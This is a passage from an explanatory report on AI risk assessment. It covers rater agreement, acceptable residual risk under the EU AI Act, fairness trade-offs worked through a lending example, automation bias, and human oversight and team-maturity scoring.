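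The point is sound, and the lending assistant illustrates it, but the variable is not ready to use. The paper's comparison is qualitative, and it gives no formula for combining the three parts into one score. It also says the multiplication sign stands for "interaction", so the equation doesn't specify a calculation. Multiplying anyway would change every harm from the system by the same factor, without changing their order. The ceiling of 2 may also be too low, because in the made-up lending example, working conditions at the bank nearly tripled the number of people wrongly left without a loan.

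The bank could also count the same problem twice. If its estimate of likelihood already accounts for officers who approve wrong summaries, a poor alignment score would count them again. The bank would do better to estimate each scenario as it would happen in a real branch, with 40 files a day, and use the three parts of the score as a checklist.

Flehmig and colleagues found no earlier method that included workplace factors in its risk equation. AI_TAF, which appeared six months before their paper, partly does so by adjusting for team maturity, though this covers only the team, not the whole workplace.

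### Whether different assessors give the same score

If two competent assessors score the same system differently, the risk level it receives depends on who scored it. No published study appears to have had several people independently score the social harms of one AI system using the same framework. The chatbot example in *AI_TAF* contains a single set of scores. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 practitioners at a large company use a tool to classify AI systems under the AI Act. The practitioners struggled with the legal definitions and the Act's scope, but the researchers were studying what help they needed more than whether they agreed with each other.

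Studies of narrower tasks give some idea of how closely raters will agree. Agreement was high in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), where eight people rated security threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents. They practised on two examples and then answered detailed questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated severity from their answers. These ratings matched the original assessor's severity band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5 per cent).

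Judging controls proved harder. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score for 60 per cent of the controls and were within one level of each other for 96.7 per cent. Most disagreements arose where documents described a control but the assessors could not find it working in the software. Many controls on social harm, such as a rule that an officer must open the original payslip, exist mainly in documents, so assessors may well disagree about them more often.

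Agreement also depends on how researchers define it. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), an expert panel rated the appropriateness and possible harm of medical actions, with 84 per cent "perfect or near-perfect" agreement. The study counted scores as agreeing even if they spread over three points of a nine-point scale. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), groups of five raters judged risks, benefits and remedies on several scales, including severity. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.69 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Kendall's W compares how people rank items, so it can be high even if one rater always gives harsher scores than another.

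The most worrying results on agreement between raters come from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to people in distress, using the same instructions. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when the scores depend almost entirely on who gave them. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors rated, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

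Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would produce a compromise that none of them believed in. The study covers only three people, who rated single responses instead of a whole system, but it shows that people with similar training and the same instructions can still disagree.

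People answer more concrete questions more consistently. When two of the headline study's researchers labelled facts such as whether a headline corrected the false claim, their agreement averaged 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Raw percentage agreement can overstate consistency. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an AI model scored the risk level of 57 interactions twice and gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.16. This can happen when nearly every case gets the same level, because most scores would then match by chance alone.

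A simple way for an organisation to check whether its scoring is consistent is to have two people, at least one of them from outside the product team, score the ten most serious harms separately before discussing them. If their scores differ because one of them didn't know that officers have 40 files a day, they can correct the score. If they disagree about how bad it is to be refused a loan without a reason, they should report both scores to whoever sets the bank's risk criteria, because an average would hide the disagreement.

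## Deciding which risks are acceptable and choosing controls

To turn a score into a decision, an organisation compares it with the criteria it set at the start. It then has four possible responses, which the bank with the lending assistant could use as follows:

- Avoid the risk by not using the assistant, or by keeping it away from the applications it handles worst.
- Reduce the risk with controls, such as making the assistant mark every page it skips.
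- Share the risk by buying insurance, or by signing a contract under which the provider pays part of any claims.
- Accept the risk, record who decided this and why, and keep watching it.

Organisations usually combine these. In the made-up figures for that bank, 684 people a year wrongly went without a loan. Suppose the bank's limit is 200. Marking skipped pages cuts the number to 450, which is still too many. Giving officers more time for each file then cuts it to 180, and the bank accepts the remaining risk.

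Sharing a risk through insurance does little for the people harmed. Insurance repays the bank, and an applicant who was refused a mortgage benefits only if some of the money reaches them. Even then, the applicant has still lost the house if the seller has sold it to someone else.

Lawmakers make similar choices for a whole society. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the AI Act as avoiding the worst risks by banning some uses, reducing high risks through mandatory requirements, and accepting minimal risks because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefit. The 2026 amendments to the Act add a new ban that starts on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the ban covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

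### Whose appetite for risk counts

The bank chose the limit of 200 itself. Such limits express an organisation's risk appetite, or how much risk it will accept. Letting an organisation set its own limit works well enough when it bears the losses, but here the applicants bear most of them.

Suppose each wrong refusal costs the bank 300 euros in lost profit and the applicant 1,500 euros in extra interest elsewhere. Giving officers more time costs 300,000 euros a year and prevents 270 wrong refusals. This saves the bank only 81,000 euros, so if it counts only its own losses, the control isn't worth buying and a limit of 450 would look sensible. But the applicants save 405,000 euros. If the bank counts their losses too, the control is worth buying, because the combined saving is 486,000 euros.

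Counting everyone's losses is an improvement, but it would also justify any change that saved the bank slightly more than the applicants lost, even if the bank didn't compensate them. Some legal scholars reject this kind of calculation when rights are at stake.

### Can an organisation accept a risk to someone else's rights?

In its strictest form, their argument has four steps:

1. A fundamental right limits how others may treat a person. It is not an asset with a price.
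2. Conduct either respects that limit or violates it, whether or not anyone can measure the damage.
3. Benefits to other people therefore cannot make up for a violation.
4. An organisation has no authority to accept a violation on behalf of the person who suffers it.

Few writers defend all four. The idea of rights as moral boundaries comes partly from Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*. In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) attribute the either-or view to the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, among others. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a standards forum, Prinzie uses the example of a system that wrongly rejects a student from a course to argue that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing a right such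 as the right to education.

Malgieri and Santos point out that assessors who look only for damage, and not for violations of rights, end up measuring effects on money and health because those are easiest to measure. They then miss harms such as a loss of privacy that causes no financial loss, or harm to a whole community.

The claim that a right is either violated or not is weaker. Malgieri and Santos accept that a court must find one or the other, but argue that interference with a right comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is worse, filming them through their living room window is worse still, and filming them on the toilet is a clear violation. European courts already measure these degrees. The EU's Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) that whether states may limit certain privacy rights depends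 on how serious the interference is and whether the public aim is important enough to match it.

This method, called proportionality, is the main reply to the strict argument. Gasiola and colleagues add that the competing interests may also be rights, since the EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. They still hold that no purpose can justify interfering with the recognised core of a right.

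Proportionality is a stricter test than cost-benefit analysis. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, the court held that a search engine's economic interest alone could not justify a potentially serious interference with privacy. An organisation applying the test asks whether its aim is legitimate, whether something less intrusive would achieve it, and whether the aim is important enough to justify the remaining interference. If a bank interferes with applicants' rights because its officers have no time to open the documents, it fails the second question, since it could lend nearly as fast by marking the relevant pages and lowering the officers' target. It would fail even if rushing saved the bank more than the applicants lost.

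The claim about authority is harder to answer. Unlike a judge, who hears both sides, a bank that weighs its profits against its applicants' rights has a stake in the outcome. EU data protection law requires private organisations to assess necessity and proportionality, but scholars disagree about whether companies should balance rights at all. According to Malgieri and Santos, Yeung and Bygrave recommend precaution when it is unclear whether a new practice would violate a right. Malgieri and Santos find this too vague to apply, because people also disagree about which violations are clear.

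The strict argument also concerns actual violations of rights, while risk management deals with the chance of a violation. Human admissions staff wrongly reject some students too, so if no risk to a right were ever acceptable, universities would have to stop selecting students.

The reply therefore shows that rights can sometimes be weighed against other interests, but it does not justify using an organisation's ordinary risk appetite to do so. The bank should rule out some actions whatever their benefit, such as refusing people loans because of their ethnicity. It can judge lesser interferences with rights by whether they are proportionate to their purpose, provided that someone who does not profit from the loans approves the limits and applicants have a say in them.

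### What Article 9(5) leaves open

Under Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" (current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page). The wording does not specify who makes this judgement. In practice the provider will usually decide, even though it pays for any further controls and other people suffer the harm.

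Lawmakers considered saying more about which risks are acceptable, and *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the drafts. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The rules on medical devices used the same phrase, and the Commission had insisted that cost should play no part in decisions under those rules. Certification bodies complained that manufacturers could not tell when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to put their cost analysis in a separate document.

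In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers should "reasonably" judge the risk acceptable, involving experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act contains neither addition, but it does keep Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible".

At least four questions remain:

- Does cost count? Engineers can nearly always add one more check, so a strict reading of "technically feasible" has no obvious stopping point. But Article 9(4) asks for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, which suggests some limit.
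- Do benefits count? A provider might argue that a useful system justifies more risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the comparison can also go the other way, because a system may remain too dangerous for what it offers after the provider has done everything possible.
- How should a provider combine the risks? Ten small disadvantages may each look acceptable, yet all fall on the same group.
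- Does the test cover misuse? Providers must estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but Article 9(2)(d) ties the required measures to risks found in intended use. Article 9(5) then refers more broadly to risks identified under the whole paragraph.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour judging cost by a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, a company can usually reject a control only when the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The bank could not use that ground to avoid spending 300,000 euros to save applicants 405,000 euros.

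The draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC would require providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it specifies no acceptable levels. An annex discusses criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, but only as guidance. While the standard was being developed, Prinzie asked other forum members for methods of defining acceptable residual risk to rights because so few existed. The only reply made the sensible recommendation to combine legal, technical and ethical views and involve the people affected, but it did not provide a method.

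Until a court or regulator settles these points, a provider can at least record who set its limits, whom it consulted, and which costs and benefits it counted.

### Controls in order of strength

Safety engineers prefer controls that remove a hazard over those that rely on people avoiding it. Article 9(5) follows a similar order, starting with design.

Suppose an employer uses software to score recorded job interviews, and the software gives low marks to candidates who stammer because it treats pauses as a sign of low confidence. The table lists possible controls, strongest first.

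| Kind of control | Example | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop or narrow the use | The employer uses the software only to schedule interviews | Recruiters may judge pauses just as harshly |
| Change the design | The provider removes pauses and speaking speed from the score, and tests the result with people who stammer | Another feature, such as the length of answers, may have the same effect |
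| Add procedures and appeals | A recruiter watches the recording before rejecting anyone, and candidates can ask for a live interview | Recruiters hurry, and candidates do not know that the score counted against them |
| Train and warn | The provider tells recruiters that scores are unreliable for people who stammer | Recruiters see the low score first and may not recognise a stammer |

A warning is a weak control because recruiters have to remember it for every candidate, while a design change works even when they are tired. However, this order of preference is only a guide. An employer that drops the software may return to recruiters who are more biased than the software was. Appeals are worth having even with a good design, because they can reveal errors nobody predicted. Human oversight, such as the recruiter's check, depends heavily on working conditions.

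Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, proposes writing values into a system as limits that engineers can test. One example is a credit-scoring model that makes more mistakes for some social groups than for others. Basir's main control is a cap on the difference between any two groups:

|FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ ε

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of positive cases that the model misses, and ε is the largest gap allowed. The system also sends uncertain cases to a person and logs overrides and appeals. An engineer can check a gap of two percentage points much more easily than an instruction to be fair. But this is a proposal with worked examples, and someone still has to choose ε and decide which error to limit, which can matter more than the size of the gap.

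### Why one model cannot meet every standard of fairness

Suppose a lender refuses loans to applicants its model predicts will default. In group A, 20 per cent of applicants would default, and in group B, 40 per cent. The lender has made two measures of the model's performance equal across the groups. Its *precision*, the share of flagged people who would default, is 0.6. Its *miss rate*, the share of defaulters it fails to flag, is 0.3.

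These figures determine the *false positive rate*, which is the share of applicants the model flags among those who would repay. Here *p* is the share of applicants who would default, *v* is the precision, *m* is the miss rate and *N* is the number of applicants.

1. The model correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*) people.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, so it wrongly flags *pN*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v* people.
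3. The number who would repay is (1 − *p*)*N*. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the rate.

False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

For group A, this is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 12 per cent. For group B, it is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7, or about 31 per cent. With 3,000 applicants in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 600 | 1,200 |
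| Would default, and the model flags them | 420 | 840 |
| Would repay | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| Would repay, but the model flags them | 280 | 560 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Miss rate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 31.1% |

A reliable applicant in group B is therefore nearly 2.7 times as likely to be refused as one in group A. Raising the model's precision to 0.9 would lower the false positive rates to about 2 and 5 per cent, but the ratio between them would stay the same, because precision and the miss rate cancel out when we divide one rate by the other. As long as the model catches some defaulters and has the same precision and miss rate in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the groups default equally often or the model never flags a reliable person.

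The lender can make the false positive rates equal if it gives up one of the other equalities. It has at least two options:

- It could find better data on group B and cut the wrong flags there from 560 to 210. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 11.7 per cent and a miss rate of 0.3. But precision would be 0.8 in group B and 0.6 in group A, so the lender would be refusing people in group A on weaker evidence.
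- It could ignore five out of every eight flags in group B, chosen at random. Precision would stay at 0.6 and the false positive rate would drop to 11.7 per cent. But the miss rate in group B would rise to about 74 per cent, and 885 people there would get loans they could not repay, up from 360.

The equation shows which combinations are possible, but the lender still has to decide whether a wrongly refused loan is worse than an unaffordable debt, and which group should bear more of the errors. The default rates may themselves result from unfair treatment, for example if earlier lenders charged group B more interest. Handling flags differently by group may also break discrimination law. The lender is still making these ethical and legal choices if it leaves them to its engineers.

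Whether the lender's model meets Basir's cap depends on which outcome is called "positive". If it is default, the false negative rate is the share of defaulters the model misses, and the model passes perfectly despite the gap between 12 and 31 per cent in wrongful refusals. If "positive" means repayment, the wrongly refused applicants are the false negatives, so the same gap would breach a strict cap.

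The conflict also arises outside lending. Cresswell (2025) notes in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that formal proofs show that, in general, no model can satisfy several common definitions of group fairness at once. Correcting one disparity can also expose another, as Amsterdam found with its welfare-check model.

### Conflicts with privacy, robustness and explanations

Controls for fairness can also undermine controls for other harms. Cresswell reviewed five aims (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty) and found ways in which pursuing any one of them could damage each of the others.

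Fairness and privacy conflict because an organisation usually needs to know people's ethnicity, age or gender to compare results across groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amended AI Act extends the legal basis for processing personal data for certain kinds of bias detection. This makes some checks easier to justify legally, but the organisation still holds sensitive data that could leak. Giving a small group more weight in training can also make the model memorise that group's records, which makes it easier for an attacker to extract information about its members.

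Protecting privacy can make a model less fair. A common technique limits how much each person's record can influence the model during training and then adds random noise. Records from small groups tend to need more influence because the model gets them wrong more often, so the limit affects them most. As a result, the model can become even less accurate for these groups.

Making a model more robust has similar side effects. Engineers can train a model on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder for attackers to fool. Cresswell reports that this tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and widen the differences in accuracy between categories. In one study covered by the review, all six defences tested made it easier to work out whether a particular person's data had been in the training set.

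Explanations help people challenge decisions, but they too can reveal information about the training data. They may describe the model's reasons less accurately for some groups, or hide its use of a sensitive characteristic. If engineers add noise to explanations to protect privacy, a rejected applicant who asks twice for an explanation may get two different reasons.

Cresswell looked for harmful interactions and focused on one or two techniques for each aim, so the review does not show how large these effects would be in a particular system. Some interactions are helpful. For example, some fairness methods protect against ordinary privacy attacks but leave the model more exposed to attackers who take group membership into account.

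Cresswell advises teams to work with users and the people the model will affect to rank their aims before development, and to measure every aim after each change. Article 9(4) also requires providers to consider how their measures interact. For the lender, this means rechecking both groups' error rates after a privacy update, even if nobody meant the update to change decisions.

### Harms that no single organisation can control

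Some harms come from many organisations at once. Suppose 50 companies sell tools that write political messages, and each adds a little to the misleading material voters see before an election. If any one of them withdrew, voters would hardly notice. Job losses can add up in the same way. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI may be able to retrain them for other jobs, but this becomes much harder if every bank replaces its loan officers in the same year.

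An organisation can reduce its own contribution to the total, but it cannot bring the total down to an acceptable level. Much of the total would also fall outside Article 9, because no single provider could reasonably reduce it. Some researchers therefore propose assessing how well a society could withstand such harms.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, suggest assessing how prepared a country is for AI risks with three kinds of indicators. *Vulnerability* covers existing conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* is the ability to respond and recover soon after a shock, which depends on things like having enough emergency staff. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training more security specialists.

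The researchers tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They identified possible improvements, including better medical stockpiles and more cybersecurity staff. The exercise was exploratory, and they did not attempt an overall score. They struggled to judge whether Australia's capacity was adequate because they had no agreed standard or comparable results from other countries. Up-to-date data were often hard to find.

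Gandhi and colleagues suggest extending the framework to overreliance on AI, emotional dependence and loss of skills, but they did not apply it to elections or jobs. For employment, an assessor might measure how many people work in jobs that AI could replace, how long unemployment benefits last, and how many retraining places are available. For elections, the indicators might include trust in news sources, how fast officials can correct a false claim about voting, and rules on political advertising. Judging how much each indicator matters is much harder than choosing the indicators, because few countries have yet been through the shock in question.

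Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a developer might use the results to give less priority to a model's cyberattack abilities in a country with strong defences. That could direct effort to where people need it most, but it could also let a developer cut its own safeguards because taxpayers have paid for good ones. National figures would also not show local risks, such as those in a town where one call centre employs half the workforce.

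The researchers want affected communities to help decide which risks to include. They note that governments are better placed to collect data on preparedness, while developers know more about what their models can do and how people use them. A bank can tell the government how many jobs it expects to cut and when, but it cannot assess the country's labour market.

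## The people who build and supervise the system

Many controls work only if somebody catches a mistake in time. A recruiter has to notice that the software gave a low score to a candidate who stammers, and a loan officer has to open the payslip that the assistant skipped. Frameworks often cover this under a single heading such as "human factors" or "human oversight", but at least three different things can go wrong.

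| Factor | How it could fail at the bank | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the people who supervise outputs | An officer trusts a tidy summary that leaves out an income | Easy access to the original documents |
| Competence of the team that builds and runs the system | Nobody in the IT team knows that the assistant skips blurred pages | Staff who can test for this |
| Incentives and authority | An officer suspects an error but has 40 files to finish | A lower target, and the power to hold a file back |

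An organisation that treats these factors as one problem can easily choose the wrong control, such as a course on automation bias for an officer who needs more time, or more time for an officer who has no way of knowing that a page is missing.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

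- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision mentions time for oversight or the career consequences for an employee who often disagrees with the system. "Support" could cover both, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

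The wording on automation bias is weak, because people who are aware of the bias can still give in to it. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

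Two people checking the same match catch more errors when they work separately. Suppose each checker misses one wrong match in five. If they work independently, both will miss only one in 25. If the second checker sees that the first has approved the match and goes along with it, the two will still miss close to one in five.

Regulators will also have to decide what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Until then, companies may rely on paperwork. An article for privacy professionals, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. Even if the chart shows which officer is responsible for oversight, it doesn't show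 whether that officer has ever reversed a recommendation.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The JRC ran a three-stage experiment to test whether professionals correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. To simulate job performance, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan worth 4.30 euros, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back, as if repaying a bank.

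The researchers used the results to train two AI advisers for hiring and two for lending. In each pair, the "generic" adviser used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" adviser left out gender and nationality and was right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with just over 91 per cent for the generic one.

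In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals worked without AI, 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers told the generic group that the adviser took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the adviser had graded each characteristic, with two minus signs next to "Female" in the researchers' example.

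The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair adviser than the generic one. Their choices differed as follows:

| Condition | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair adviser | Bias disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic adviser | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Even when the adviser graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either adviser. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main pattern as "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to follow AI advice, rather than automation bias.

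Yet this weak influence was enough to turn a bias against men into a bias against women. A manager who saw staff often overriding the system might conclude that oversight was working, even while the system shifted decisions against one group. Counting overrides would not reveal this, so the organisation has to compare the final decisions for each group.

German participants also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian participants tended to prefer Italian ones. These biases influenced choices about equally in all three conditions, so even the fair adviser did not reduce their effect.

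The task was artificial, the sums of money were small and nobody lost a real job or loan. Warning or reassuring participants about their adviser and showing them its grades was not enough to make them resist the generic adviser more than the fair one. The experiment cannot show whether these measures helped a little, because every participant with an adviser received the message and saw the grades.

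### How common is automation bias?

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that people can make with an automated aid: following wrong advice (an error of commission) and missing a problem that the aid did not flag (an error of omission). At the bank, an officer might refuse someone because the summary is wrong, or approve an unaffordable loan because the assistant never mentioned a second debt.

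Estimates of how often people follow incorrect advice vary a great deal between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and the rate was 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. The design could measure only errors of commission, so these figures exclude problems that people missed because the system did not flag them.

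The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The first finding supports the earlier concern about the bank's software, where agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification.

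Some experiments may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence or none.

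This is encouraging, but experts in a study may have more time and attention than they do at work. An officer with 40 files a day has expert knowledge but, like the online workers, also has a strong incentive to hurry. Behaviour can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. A trial lasting a few weeks may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use a tool in its second year.

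### Explanations, training and deciding first

Explanations can make overreliance worse, because reasons may make an answer seem more convincing. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the bank's assistant linked each income figure to its source payslip, an officer could check the figure in seconds. A list showing how much weight the model gave to income, age and debts would not reveal a missing payslip.

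Experience does not necessarily teach people when to distrust a system. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI output and concludes that it is hard to help them when they know the AI is usually but not always right.

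Training might work better if it includes the system's actual mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations, and notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour. The bank could show officers ten summaries with missing pages on their first day. A general warning would probably be less useful, because the explicit warning about discrimination seemed to achieve little in the JRC experiment.

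Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Psychologists call this a "cognitive forcing function", and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces overreliance. At the bank, officers would have to work from the original documents, since the assistant's summary could mislead them even without a recommendation. They would also lose most of the time the assistant saves them.

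The bank could use this procedure for one file in ten and compare the results with the rest. It should choose those files at random, because if it used only files that the assistant recommended refusing, officers would soon work out the recommendation.

### When overseers add errors

A reviewer can catch most of an AI system's errors and still make the results worse by overriding correct answers. Suppose a system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. If the reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors but also overrides 57 of the correct answers, 20 errors remain and 57 are added, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 77.

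Review reduces the total number of errors only if good corrections outnumber bad ones. This gets harder as a system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct answers to wrongly change. In this example, review would reduce errors only if the reviewer overrode fewer than 30 of the 950 correct answers, or about 3 per cent.

The total number of errors can hide differences, so the bank should count wrongful refusals and unaffordable loans separately, and for each group of applicants. It can do this by mixing old files with known answers into officers' normal work, after telling staff. It would then learn how many errors officers correct and how many they introduce.

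Human oversight sometimes succeeds. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine mention child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It probably helps that a social worker may know things about a family that no database contains. The professionals in the JRC study similarly thought they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than the AI could. That may be true of an officer who interviews the applicant, but much less so of one who sees only the AI's summary.

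### How AI_TAF measures a team's maturity

AI_TAF adjusts a system's risk level for the maturity of the responsible team. To score maturity, a risk manager rates how well a set of statements fits the team. The statements cover qualities such as proactivity, responsibility, ethics, innovation, resilience, collaboration, technical proficiency and compliance. The risk manager averages the ratings for each quality, weights the averages by how relevant the organisation considers each quality, and combines them into one score. Technical staff and other users have separate questionnaires.

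*trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025) presents an online tool for producing this score. Unlike in the original description, the team answers the questions about itself and every quality has the same weight. In a team of up to about eight people, members discuss their answers and the manager submits one set. In a larger team, each person answers anonymously and the tool calculates the average.

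The questionnaire covers 13 qualities. Twelve are general, such as integrity, problem-solving, motivation, following policies and openness to outside advice. The other is technical proficiency, which for people who use AI in their work means interpreting its output critically and recognising bias. This is close to what Article 14 expects of an overseer, but it counts for only one thirteenth of the total. Loan officers who gave themselves 1 for it and 5 for everything else would still average about 4.7 out of 5.

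Weights set by the organisation could correct this or make it worse. A bank that gives the most weight to compliance and collaboration, and happens to be good at both, would score higher than one that gives more weight to recognising bias.

To protect privacy, the tool keeps only a running total and the number of answers, and discards individual scores. Staff may answer more honestly as a result, but the risk manager cannot see whether they disagree. Ten scores of 3 give the same result as five scores of 5 and five of 1, even if the low scores come from the people who check the outputs. In a small team, junior members may also hesitate to contradict the manager who is collecting the answers.

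### What the validation shows

The tests that Kioskli and colleagues report show that the tool calculates scores as intended, but they cannot show that real teams with high scores catch more errors. Experts and practitioners from several sectors first reviewed the questions for clarity, relevance and completeness. The developers then wrote scripts that filled in the questionnaire as imaginary teams at different levels of maturity, and teams with better answers received better scores and more advanced advice. Kioskli and colleagues call the tool "empirically validated", which is a broader claim than this evidence supports.

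The tool's only reported trial in a real organisation was at a European healthcare provider that uses AI to help with diagnosis. The technical team scored 3.9 out of 5 and the cybersecurity team 3.5. Managers used the results to prioritise training in resilience and mentoring between teams. Three months later, the teams rated themselves 0.3 to 0.4 points higher in their weak areas.

The trial had no comparison group, and people who have just finished a course may rate themselves higher even if they work as before. The trial also left out the clinicians who use the system's output, even though they are best placed to notice a wrong diagnosis.

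Kioskli and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can be biased, that they have not finished testing the questionnaire's reliability across sectors, and that they have little evidence linking higher scores to fewer incidents. They all work for trustilio, the company that developed the tool. More evidence may come from the EU project behind AI_TAF, which had started pilots in seven fields by June 2025, according to *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans*, a report in CORDIS, the EU's research database. At that point, the pilots were still setting up their systems and had no results on errors or harm.

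Until such results exist, a confident team could wrongly lower its own risk score. Suppose two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both start with a medium risk. The team at one hospital tests itself with known errors, finds that it misses a third of them, and rates its maturity as low. The team at the other has never run such a test and rates its maturity as high. AI_TAF would raise the risk to high at the first hospital and lower it to low at the second, even though the second team knows less about its own weaknesses.

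The idea of adjusting risk for maturity comes from cybersecurity. *A Practical Human-Centric Risk Management (Hrm) Methodology* (2024) argued that risk calculations should account for the maturity of users' security practices. This makes sense for phishing, because a careful employee who ignores a fake email stops the attack. But a careful, motivated team can run a biased model for years if nobody compares its results across groups.

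A safer approach is to use the questionnaire to decide what training a team needs, without adjusting the risk level. If the team later shows on test cases that it catches errors, the organisation can lower its estimate of the harm directly.

### Time, authority and careers

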